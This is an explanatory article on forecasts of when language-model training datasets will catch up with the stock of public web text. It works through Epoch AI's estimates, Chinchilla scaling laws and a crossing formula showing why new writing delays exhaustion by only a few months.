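# Why slow growth of web text barely delays the exhaustion of AI training data

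## What it means to run out of training text

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text people have written and posted on the public web. Developers have trained successive models on more and more of it. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI began to forecast when the largest training datasets would match the whole usable supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) forecasts that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.

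People write new text every day, but this growth in supply hardly delays the date when developers run out of training text. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth of 0 to 10 percent a year, and they remark that their conclusions are not very sensitive to the figure.

New web text barely delays exhaustion because demand grows much faster than supply. The stock of text grows by a few percent a year, while the largest datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that pace, a dataset grows 5 percent in roughly three weeks, so if a year of new writing adds 5 percent to the stock, it delays exhaustion by only those three weeks. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) describe the same imbalance in terms of computation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Web data grows 3 percent a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training (the long first phase of training, on general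 text) grows fourfold. If dataset growth slowed to 10 or 20 percent a year, new writing would delay exhaustion by much longer.

### Tokens, stocks and datasets

A token is the unit of text a language model reads. It can be a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so a 400-word page is about 500 tokens and an 80,000-word novel is about 100,000. The exact count depends on the software that splits the text, though Villalobos and colleagues found no large difference between the common programs.

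An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Forecasters often state growth in fractions of an OOM because the fractions add up from year to year. A dataset that grows by 0.38 OOM a year becomes 2.4 times as large each year, and ten times as large in a little over two and a half years.

The raw stock is all public human-written text in existence at a given time, measured in tokens before any filtering. Nobody can count it directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimate the part that search engines index. They multiply the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divide by about four bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they get 510 trillion tokens for 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The central figure is about as much text as five billion novels.

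Much of this text is too poor to train on. The effective stock is the raw stock without that poor text, adjusted upward because models can gain from training on the rest several times. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a shorter summary of the revised paper, estimates that repeated training multiplies the usable stock by two to five. It puts the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Similarly, if a school library keeps 250 of 1,000 donated books, and pupils who reread those 250 learn as much as they would from 600 fresh books, the library's effective stock is 600 books.

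Dataset size is the number of tokens used to train one model, counting each item once. Our World in Data (2026) illustrates this with a person learning to identify birds. Someone who studies 100 different photos has a dataset of 100, however many times they look at each photo. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to 150 million novels. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which Alibaba released a year later.

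An epoch is one complete pass through a dataset in training (the term is unrelated to the research group Epoch AI). A student who reads a textbook three times has done three epochs on it. Developers typically train large models for one to four epochs.

The effective stock counts rereading but dataset size doesn't, so the two don't quite match. The forecasts therefore project how much fresh text a developer would want for a single pass, then assess whether the usable part of the web, reread a few times, could replace it.

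### Why training does not use text up

During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Training leaves the text unchanged, so many firms can train models on the same encyclopedia article and use it again next year.

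Economists call data nonrival because one person's use of it takes nothing from another's. Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, contrasts it with oil, which is rival because whatever one person burns is gone for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, apply the point to machine learning, where any number of algorithms can use the same data at once without reducing what is available to others.

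The comparison with oil is popular nonetheless. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, called training data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that there is only one internet, as Computing reported in *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. His underlying point was that computation grows while the internet more or less does not, which is the imbalance Kim and colleagues also describe. But the comparison wrongly suggests that training uses up text, and anyone who takes it literally will make the wrong calculation.

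The right sum for an oil field adds up everything that people have ever pumped out of it. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, works it out for consumption that grows by a fixed percentage a year. Let r₀ be the present yearly consumption, k its growth rate and R the reserve. Total consumption over the next T years is (r₀/k)(e^(kT) − 1). The field is empty when this total equals R, which gives

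T = (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1).

A reserve 100 times the present yearly consumption would last 100 years if use stayed constant, but about 30 years if use grew by 7 percent a year.

Training text runs out when the largest single dataset reaches the size of the effective stock. Dataset sizes are not added together over time, because training on text doesn't use it up. Villalobos and colleagues plot dataset size and the stock in tokens by year. The dataset curve rises steeply and crosses the nearly flat stock curve in 2028 in the median case. After that, all the text is still there, but developers can no longer train the next model on a larger dataset of public human text than the last one.

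Training on text does not use it up, so the stock runs out only when a single dataset grows as large as the stock. Suppose the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens and fifty developers each train one model a year on 10 trillion. The largest dataset is a thirtieth of the stock, and it would be the same fraction if five developers or five hundred used text on that scale. If training consumed text the way burning consumes oil, the fifty developers would use 500 trillion tokens a year and empty the stock in about seven months. Because it does not, the text never runs out if nobody builds a larger dataset, even if the stock stops growing. Only growth in the largest dataset brings exhaustion closer, so the date depends heavily on how fast that dataset grows.

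New supply also affects the exhaustion of oil and text differently. Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, notes that the quantity of oil is fixed, while people and firms keep producing data. Most people who doubt the forecasts think of this difference first. An oil discovery equal to one year's consumption replaces what was used that year. A year of new writing delays the exhaustion of text only slightly, because it adds a few percent to the stock while the largest training dataset grows by a factor of 2.4.

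### Why developers wanted larger datasets

The demand comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that predict how well a model will do from its size, its training data and the computation spent on it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 400 billion or more tokens. One of the formulas they fitted is

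L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because human text is not fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows and the last one shrinks as the data grows. A developer who enlarges only the model will soon find that the data term dominates the loss.

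Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Compute-optimal training means choosing the model size and dataset size that produce the best model for that amount of computation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Researchers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, were trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

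Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier experiments' use of one schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) regardless of the length of the run. This understated how well a model can do on less text when the schedule fits the run. They estimated the proportions in three ways and found that data should grow as computation to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points above Gopher.

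Chinchilla's figures work out at 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became the usual rule of thumb. The square-root rule follows from it in two lines. If D = 20N, then computation C = 6ND = 6D²/20, and so

D = √(20C/6).

A hundredfold increase in computation therefore requires ten times the text. Villalobos and colleagues use this equation for one of their two projections of dataset size and extrapolate the past trend for the other. They also use it to calculate that a developer would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train optimally on the whole stock, which is 400 trillion tokens at the point where their curves cross.

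Epoch AI (2026), on a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, close to the 2.4 that Villalobos and colleagues found by fitting a line to past dataset sizes. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since both use one research group's records and some of the same models.

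The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the square-root growth of the optimal dataset with computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports optimal ratios of only 10 to 12 on two newer web datasets, with no clear trend as computation rises. Halving the ratio would cut the optimal dataset by about 30 percent at every level of computation. The dataset would still grow by the same factor each year, so it would reach the size of the stock about five months later, and the stock's growth would matter no more than before.

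In practice developers have mostly departed from the optimum in the other direction, by overtraining, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal. They usually do this because a smaller model costs less to run, and a developer who expects many users may accept some waste in training to get one. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues note that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, is overtrained by a factor of almost 100, and the 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of 10. Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same computation, which brings the crossing forward by about a year.

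### Exhaustion of public text is not a halt in AI progress

The forecasters do not conclude that AI will stop improving when training text runs out. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch AI's earlier forecast, says only that exhaustion "might slow down ML progress". In the revised paper, they expect that developers will probably get past the bottleneck by other means.

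One of these needs no new data, because a developer can keep the dataset fixed and go on enlarging the model. In the formula above, the middle term keeps shrinking while the data term stays constant, so the gains get smaller and finally level off. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling would. After that, progress would need something else, and they consider text generated by models, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from each token. In 2024, they thought generated text had been shown to work mainly in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

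They also consider paying people to write more, the only remedy that would enlarge the stock of human text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or almost 90 trillion tokens, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If all of these tokens were fit for training, and training on them repeatedly multiplied their value by five, the effective stock would grow from 300 trillion to about 740 trillion tokens. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the addition in about a year.

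## The arithmetic of two growth rates

The exhaustion date, when the largest training dataset catches up with the effective stock, depends on the current size of each and how fast each grows. From these four numbers, you can calculate the date and how far new writing shifts it with simple arithmetic.

The example below assumes an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and a largest dataset of 10 trillion, round numbers close to those of Villalobos and colleagues for 2024. The size of the largest dataset is multiplied each year by a growth factor, G, of 2.4, which is 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The stock grows by a yearly percentage, g, which the example first sets at 5 percent, the middle of their range.

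| Years from start | Largest dataset (trillion tokens) | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Stock divided by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 | 24 | 315 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 58 | 331 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 138 | 347 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 331 | 365 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 794 | 383 | 0.5 |

In the first year the stock gains 15 trillion tokens and the dataset gains 14 trillion. Those figures are a poor guide to later years, because the dataset's additions grow as fast as the dataset does. In the fourth year the dataset gains 193 trillion tokens while the stock gains 17 trillion, and the dataset catches up with the stock about six weeks into the fifth year.

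The ratio of stock to dataset size, in the last column, is easier to follow than the token counts. It starts at 30, which is the initial gap. Each year the dataset grows 2.4-fold and the stock 1.05-fold, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of 2.4/1.05, or about 2.29, until it reaches 1 and text runs out.

### The crossing formula

Let S₀ be the effective stock in the starting year and D₀ the largest dataset in that year. After T years of steady growth, the stock is S₀(1 + g)^T and the dataset is D₀ × G^T. At the exhaustion date they are equal:

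S₀(1 + g)^T = D₀ × G^T.

Dividing both sides by D₀ and by (1 + g)^T puts the sizes on the left and the growth on the right:

S₀/D₀ = (G/(1 + g))^T.

The left side is the gap. On the right is the yearly shrinking factor of 2.28, raised to the number of years. Logarithms bring T down from the exponent:

log(S₀/D₀) = T × (log G − log(1 + g)),

which gives

T = log(S₀/D₀) / (log G − log(1 + g)).

Any logarithm base works, but base ten expresses everything in orders of magnitude (OOM). The 30-fold gap is 1.477 OOM. The dataset grows by 0.38 OOM a year, and 5 percent stock growth is 0.021 OOM a year. The dataset therefore closes 0.359 OOM of the gap each year and catches up with the stock in 4.12 years. If the stock did not grow at all, this would take 1.477/0.38, or 3.89 years.

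The formula is the same as for a chase, where the time to catch up is the distance divided by the difference in speed. Suppose a car travelling at 38 km/h is following a walker who is 147.7 km ahead and moving at 2.1 km/h. The car catches the walker in 4.11 hours. It would take 3.89 hours if the walker stood still, so walking delays the car by about 14 minutes.

Doubling times give the same answer. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year always takes the same time to double, as Bartlett explains using 5 percent growth. The stock, growing at 5 percent a year, doubles in 14 years, while the dataset doubles in nine and a half months. The dataset needs 4.9 doublings to grow 30-fold, which take 3.89 years. In that time the stock completes little more than a quarter of one doubling.

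Epoch AI made a similar estimate based on computation in a 2024 report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030. It put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens after deduplication, some 30 times the size of the largest known training datasets. Under the square-root rule, 30 times the text requires 900 times the computation. Computation that grows fourfold a year takes 4.9 years to grow 900-fold, and Epoch AI's own figure was about five years. Fourfold annual growth in computation doubles the compute-optimal dataset each year, so the crossing formula also gives 4.9 years (log 30/log 2). That is a year longer than in the example above only because datasets double each year instead of growing 2.4-fold.

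Kim and colleagues compare 3 percent annual growth in web data with fourfold annual growth in computation. The 3 percent can be used directly as the growth rate of the stock, but G should be the square root of the growth in computation, which is 2. Computation is growing faster than text, but about half of that imbalance, measured in orders of magnitude, goes into larger models and does not bring the exhaustion date any closer. With a gap of 30 and G = 2, exhaustion comes after 5.13 years, 2.6 months later than with a fixed stock. Setting G to 4 would wrongly give two and a half years and a delay of under three weeks.

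### How much stock growth adds

The delay is the difference between the exhaustion date with a growing stock and the date with a fixed one. Call the fixed-stock time T₀. Since log(1 + g) is zero when the stock does not grow, T₀ = log(S₀/D₀)/log G. Dividing T by T₀ cancels the gap:

T/T₀ = log G / (log G − log(1 + g)).

Subtracting 1 leaves the delay as a share of the fixed-stock time:

delay/T₀ = log(1 + g) / (log G − log(1 + g)).

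For 5 percent stock growth, this share is 0.021/0.359, or 5.9 percent. It doesn't depend on how much text exists, which is useful because estimates of the stock span a wide range.

The formula implies that if the dataset grows n times as fast as the stock, with both rates in OOM, the stock's growth delays exhaustion by 1/(n − 1) of the time a fixed stock would last. In the example, 0.38 is about 18 times 0.021, so the delay is about a seventeenth of that time.

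The table below gives the results for several rates of stock growth. It also repeats the calculation with G = 3.7, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth factor across language datasets.

| Stock growth a year | Years to exhaustion, G = 2.4 | Delay | Years to exhaustion, G = 3.7 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.89 | none | 2.60 | none |
| 2% | 3.98 | 1.1 months | 2.64 | 0.5 months |
| 5% | 4.12 | 2.8 months | 2.70 | 1.2 months |
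| 10% | 4.36 | 5.7 months | 2.80 | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 4.91 | 12.3 months | 3.02 | 5.1 months |

At 5 percent growth, the delay is 2.8 months, less than a quarter of the time between Meta's releases of Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch AI's records show that the training dataset doubled from 15 to 30 trillion tokens between those releases.

The columns also show that the exhaustion date is more sensitive to dataset growth than to stock growth. Raising stock growth from zero to 10 percent, the full range that Villalobos and colleagues allow, moves the date by 5.7 months when G is 2.4. Raising G from 2.4 to 3.7 with a fixed stock moves it by more than 15 months. A better estimate of dataset growth would therefore probably improve a forecast more than a better estimate of stock growth.

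Each percentage point of stock growth adds slightly more delay than the one before, because the dataset then catches up with the stock more slowly. The first 10 points add 5.7 months and the next 10 add 6.6 months. The effect becomes large only when the stock grows almost as fast as the dataset.

### A year of new text takes the dataset 20 days

A stock of text that grows 5 percent a year gains 0.021 orders of magnitude in that time. A training dataset that grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year matches that gain in 0.021/0.38 of a year, or about 20 days. It takes eight days to match a year of 2 percent stock growth and 40 days to match a year of 10 percent growth.

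Each year of new writing delays exhaustion by only 20 days, but the total delay is 2.8 months because the dataset takes almost four years to catch up with the stock. If the stock were fixed, the dataset would match it in 3.89 years. The text written in that time adds 79 days. The text written during those 79 days adds another four days, and the text written during those four days adds about six hours. Further additions are negligible, so the total is 84 days.

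Calculating backward from the exhaustion date also gives a delay of 84 days. By that date, four years of new writing have increased the stock by 22 percent, from 300 to 367 trillion tokens. The extra 67 trillion is nearly seven times the size of the dataset at the start of the example. But the dataset is so large by the end, and growing so quickly, that it adds the same 67 trillion tokens in only 84 days.

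This also explains why the comparison at the start of the period is misleading. A stock that gains 15 trillion tokens a year looks plentiful to a developer who uses 10 trillion, because one year's new text would more than fill the training set. Near the crossing, the dataset grows by almost 0.9 trillion tokens a day, so 15 trillion tokens would cover only about 17 days of growth.

### What it would take to delay exhaustion by a year

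Rearranging the formula shows how fast the stock would have to grow to produce a given delay. If d is the delay in years, then

1 + g = G^(d/(T₀ + d)).

In the example, the stock must grow about 1.9 percent a year to delay exhaustion by one month and 10.5 percent a year to delay it by six. A one-year delay requires 19.6 percent, nearly twice the top of the range in Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, and a two-year delay requires about 35 percent.

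For the time to exhaustion to double from 3.89 years to 7.77, the stock would have to grow by about 55 percent a year. The delay equals the fixed-stock time when n is 2, meaning that the stock grows half as fast as the dataset in OOM. The dataset grows by 0.38 OOM a year, so the stock would have to grow by 0.19 OOM, a factor of 1.55. The dataset grows 30-fold in the first 3.89 years and 30-fold again in the second, reaching 9,000 trillion tokens, and the stock would have to reach the same size. People would have to write and publish 29 times as much usable text in under eight years as had accumulated in all the time before.

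Even generous assumptions about new data fall well short of this. For a scenario in which the supply of data in 2030 is very large, Epoch AI assumed, among other things, that the combined stock of text and visual data would double by then. If text alone doubled between 2024 and 2030, it would grow by about 12 percent a year, which would delay exhaustion in the example by seven months.

### Fixed additions instead of compound growth

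The stock of web text need not grow by a steady percentage. If the same number of people keep writing at the same rate, they add a fixed amount of text each year, and the percentage growth falls as the stock gets larger. This might seem important, since the training dataset gains on the stock through compound growth.

Over four years it hardly matters. Suppose people add 15 trillion effective tokens every year, the same as in the first year of 5 percent growth. The condition for exhaustion, in trillions of tokens, becomes

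300 + 15T = 10 × 2.4^T.

We can no longer solve for T by taking logarithms, but trial and error finds it quickly. At T = 4.10 years, both sides are a little over 361 trillion. With compound growth of 5 percent, the answer was 4.12 years, so switching to fixed additions brings exhaustion forward by about six days.

The difference is small because 5 percent growth has little time to compound. It raises the yearly addition from 15 trillion tokens in the first year to just over 17 trillion in the fourth. At the crossing, the compounding stock is about 5 trillion tokens larger than the stock with fixed additions, and the dataset grows by that much in less than a week. The difference becomes large over longer periods. After 50 years, fixed additions would bring the stock to 1,050 trillion tokens, and compound growth would bring it to about 3,440 trillion.

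Real yearly additions may neither stay fixed nor grow by a constant percentage. Villalobos and colleagues found, for example, that the number of posts and comments added to Reddit, a large discussion site, grew close to linearly from 2011. If additions to the whole stock began at 15 trillion tokens a year and rose by anything up to 5 percent a year, the stock in the example would run out in 4.10 to 4.12 years. The pattern of additions therefore makes almost no difference to a forecast of exhaustion within a few years.

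### The size of the gap

The formula uses only the logarithm of the stock's size, so even a large error in the estimate changes the date only modestly. Bartlett drew the same general conclusion about oil, that when use grows exponentially, people can judge how long a resource will last without an accurate estimate of its size.

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the effective stock runs from 10 to 100 times the size of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If the stock does not grow, exhaustion comes after 2.6 years at the low end and 5.3 years at the high end. That difference of more than two and a half years is about a dozen times the delay from 5 percent stock growth in the main example.

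A wider gap also lengthens the delay, because the stock has longer to grow. Stock growth of 5 percent delays exhaustion by 1.9 months when the gap is 10 and by 3.7 months when it is 100. Both delays are 5.9 percent of the time exhaustion would take with a fixed stock. That share stays the same as the gap narrows over time, so the delay gets shorter. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens leave a gap of only about 8 against a stock of 300 trillion, and 5 percent stock growth from that point would delay exhaustion by 1.7 months.

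One-off changes to the gap can easily outweigh years of stock growth. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private instant messages, which developers are unlikely to use at scale for legal reasons, would increase the stock of text by 50 percent and delay a bottleneck by less than a year. With G at 2.4 and an otherwise fixed stock, the formula gives 5.6 months. They also estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly 760 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion on the indexed web, and that using this text would delay a bottleneck by "a couple years". If the same share of it were usable and G stayed at 2.4, the delay would be about one year, so their estimate looks a little high.

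A change in how developers train can shift the gap the other way. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn by filling in masked words anywhere in a passage rather than predicting the next one. In single-pass training, these models needed two to five times as much text as ordinary language models for the same computation. If the leading developers all switched to them and used single-pass training, they would want two to five times as much text, and exhaustion would come 9 to 22 months sooner. Ni and colleagues found that the optimal dataset still grows roughly as the square root of computation, so G would stay much the same, and so would the delay as a share of the fixed-stock time. These models can also reread the same text many more times than ordinary ones before they get worse, so a developer short of text would be unlikely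 to train them in a single pass.

### When stock growth would matter

In the formula, g is the growth rate of the effective stock, which can differ from that of the raw stock. If the raw stock grows by 5 percent a year but new pages are half as likely as old ones to be fit for training, the effective stock grows by 2.5 percent. The delay in the example then falls from 2.8 months to about six weeks. If new pages are more likely than old ones to be fit, the delay is longer than 2.8 months. A better filter that makes more of the old pages usable raises S₀ once and doesn't change g.

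The delay is short only while the dataset grows much faster than the stock. Researchers still assumed this in June 2026, when Xu, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that computation is growing faster than the supply of natural-language data. But they cite Villalobos and colleagues for this claim, as Kim and colleagues do, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

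As G falls towards 1 + g, the denominator of the formula approaches zero and the exhaustion date moves later without limit. Stock growth lengthens the wait by half when n is 3 and triples it when n is 1.5. If G equals 1 + g, the ratio between the stock and the dataset stays at 30, so the dataset never catches up. If G is smaller still, the stock grows faster than the dataset. The formula then gives a negative T, which is the time in the past when the two would have been equal had they always grown at these rates.

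If the stock instead grows by fixed additions, its percentage growth keeps falling, so any dataset that grows by a steady percentage will eventually overtake it, however small that percentage is. The choice between fixed additions and compound growth changes the exhaustion date by six days in the example, but here it would determine whether text ever runs out.

Training does not use text up, and this matters more when datasets grow slowly. Suppose an oil reserve is 30 times the present yearly consumption, and a fixed stock of text is 30 times the size of the largest dataset. If consumption and dataset size both grew 2.4-fold a year, the oil would run out in 3.8 years by Bartlett's method, and the largest dataset would match the stock of text in 3.9 years. The two times are close because nearly all the oil would be burned in the last year or two. If both grew by 7 percent a year, the oil would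 last about 16 years, while the largest dataset would take about 50 years to match the stock of text.

The formula also assumes that G is constant. If G changes, the calculation has to go year by year, dividing the ratio of stock to dataset by that year's G/(1 + g) until it reaches 1. If growth slows as the dataset nears the size of the stock, new writing has more time to accumulate than the formula allows for. A slowdown is plausible. The news site ForkLog reported in April 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Qwen3 had used 36 trillion a year earlier, and growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would have taken that to about 86 trillion. However, one company's dataset does not show how large the largest one is, and developers often keep the size of their datasets secret.

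## Published projections and how much stock growth moves them

Since 2022, forecasters have published median dates for the exhaustion of public text that range from 2024 to 2040. Most of these dates come from Epoch AI. Stock growth delays the date for ordinary web text by more than a year in Epoch's first full forecast, and by about three months with the inputs of its 2024 revision. The forecasters mostly published dates, not delays, so the delays here are new calculations from their inputs, using the crossing formula.

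### A limit without a date

In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), a blogger writing as nostalgebraist estimated how much high-quality text existed and compared it with the amount compute-optimal training requires. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the post concluded that there was enough text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Compute-optimal datasets grow in proportion to model size, so the limit was 1.6 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 trillion.

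The estimate by nostalgebraist assumed a fixed stock, but growth would hardly have changed it because the gap between dataset size and the stock was so small. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would close a 1.6-fold gap in six and a half months, and stock growth of 7 percent a year would add 16 days. The estimate was wrong because it put the stock too low. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly seven times as much text as nostalgebraist's limit.

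### Epoch AI's forecast of November 2022

Villalobos and colleagues made separate forecasts for low-quality and high-quality text. Their low-quality category covers nearly everything people write online. Their high-quality category covers books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, all of which editors, reviewers or readers have checked in some way.

For the broad stock, they estimated each year's writing by multiplying the world's population, the share of it online and the average amount a user writes. They took population from United Nations projections, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet access and held the average per user constant. The stock is the sum of all the years so far. Once nearly everyone is online, the yearly additions level off and the stock's percentage growth falls, reaching 1 percent by 2100 in their projection.

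Villalobos and colleagues estimated the broad stock in five ways. One estimate, based on the number of websites in search indexes, had no growth rate. The table gives the other four and the combined figure. The last two columns are calculated with the crossing formula. The calculations start from the largest dataset of October 2022, which had 2 trillion words, and double its size every 15.8 months (a factor of 1.69 a year), as Villalobos and colleagues did.

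| Basis of the estimate | Stock (trillion words) | Stock growth a year | Exhaustion date by the formula | Delay from stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All digitally recorded speech and writing | 146,000 | 5.2% | 2046.3 | 2.3 years |
| Text by all internet users | 2,010 | 8.14% | 2038.2 | 2.3 years |
| Large platforms, scaled up | 441 | 8.14% | 2034.8 | 1.8 years |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 96 | 16.68% | 2033.2 | 3.0 years |
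| Combined estimate | 741 | 7.15% | 2035.7 | 1.7 years |

The Common Crawl row has the smallest stock and the longest delay, because its growth rate is twice as high as any other. That rate probably overstates the growth in human-written text, because a crawl also counts pages written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text by August 2026.

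With the combined figures, a fixed stock would last 11.2 years and a growing one 12.9, so new writing adds 1.7 years. Villalobos and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval for stock growth of 6.41 to 17.49 percent. Growth at the low end would delay exhaustion by 1.5 years, and growth at the high end by 5.0 years. The projected decline in growth would shorten the delay by only about seven weeks if the rate fell in a straight line from 7.15 percent in 2022 to 1 percent in 2100.

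Stock growth mattered in this forecast because the dataset had a 370-fold gap to close and was growing only 7.6 times as fast as the stock, measured in orders of magnitude. In the last section's example, it was growing 18 times as fast.

### The published dates come earlier than the formula's

Villalobos and colleagues published a median date of 2032.4 for the broad stock, with a 90 percent interval from 2028.4 to 2039.2. The formula gives 2035.7, more than three years later. That gap is about twice the 1.7-year delay that the formula gives for stock growth, so the delay estimate warrants some caution.

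The dates projected in 2022 came from a simulation that drew its inputs from ranges, so a formula using central values need not reproduce the simulation's median. The formula gives 2032.4 if the stock is reduced to about 160 trillion words or if datasets double every 12 months, and both values are within the paper's intervals. The interval for the stock runs from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words. According to the paper, the top of that interval comes from the two models its researchers trusted least, and a single rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words. The smaller stock brings the delay down to 1.3 years and the faster doubling to 1.0. Stock growth therefore moved the date projected in 2022 by between 1.0 and 1.7 years.

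Their second projection based demand on the computing power they expected developers to have. It gave a median exhaustion date of 2040.5, with an interval from 2034.6 to 2048.9. Datasets would catch up with the combined stock that late if they grew by an average of about 50 percent a year. At that pace, stock growth of 7.15 percent delays exhaustion by about three years, and by more if dataset growth slows towards the end.

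They put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, only 4.5 times the largest dataset, and assumed that it grows by 4 to 5 percent a year, like the world economy, because professionals write much of it. According to the formula, this growth delays exhaustion by about three months. Their simulation gave median exhaustion dates of 2024.5 based on the historical trend and 2024.1 based on computation. The formula gives 2025.9, which is again later than the simulation. Both mismatches would arise if the simulated datasets started out larger, or the simulated stocks smaller, than the central figures.

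The forecasters put limited weight on all these dates. They called it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use and production would continue with no major innovation in data efficiency. The Epoch AI staff who were polled gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

### Seven percent against 200 percent

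In April 2024, Stanford's annual AI Index still gave 2024 as the date when high-quality text would run out, and newspapers repeated it. Quach (2024), *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported on the news site Semafor that Epoch AI was already revising its estimates. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, now expected there to be enough public data for another five or six years, because text outside the most reputable sources looked more useful than it once had.

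Sevilla also told Quach that data on the internet was growing by about 7 percent a year and the data used for training by 200 percent. Growth of 200 percent is a tripling, or 0.477 OOM a year, and growth of 7 percent is 0.029 OOM. Demand therefore grows about 16 times as fast as supply, and training datasets grow by the same factor in 22 days as the stock of text does in a year. Dividing 200 by 7 would wrongly give a ratio of 29 and a period of 13 days. If the stock is 30 times the size of the datasets, its growth delays exhaustion by 2.4 months, on top of the 3.1 years it would take with a fixed stock.

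The two rates are inconsistent with the horizon of five or six years. For text to last that long at those rates, the usable stock would have to be 170 to 490 times the size of the largest dataset. Two months later, Epoch AI published a stock estimate of about 30 times the largest dataset and a growth factor of 2.4, or 140 percent growth. Sevilla was probably giving a reporter round numbers, and the error hardly affects what the rates imply about new writing.

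### The revised forecast of June 2024

The new version of the forecast comes down to four steps. The first gives the effective stock:

effective stock = raw stock × usable share × gain from repetition.

Multiplying a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens by 20 percent and 3.2, the geometric midpoints of the other two ranges, gives about 320 trillion tokens, close to the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues published.

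The stock then grows at a constant rate g from 2024 to year y:

S(y) = S₂₀₂₄ × (1 + g)^(y − 2024).

They let g range from 0 to 10 percent, a simpler treatment than the population model of 2022. The remaining two steps project the largest dataset, once from its past growth of 0.38 OOM a year and once from the computation C that they expect developers to use:

D(y) = D₂₀₂₄ × 10^(0.38 × (y − 2024)) and D(y) = √(20 × C(y)/6).

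The two projections start at similar levels. Llama 3.1 405B used the most training computation of any 2024 model in Epoch AI's records, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the square-root rule, the recommended dataset for that much computation is 11 trillion tokens, and Meta used 16 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight and compared the mixture with the stock. The median crossing is in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The crossing formula gives 4.12 years from 2024 for the central case with 5 percent stock growth, which matches the simulation.

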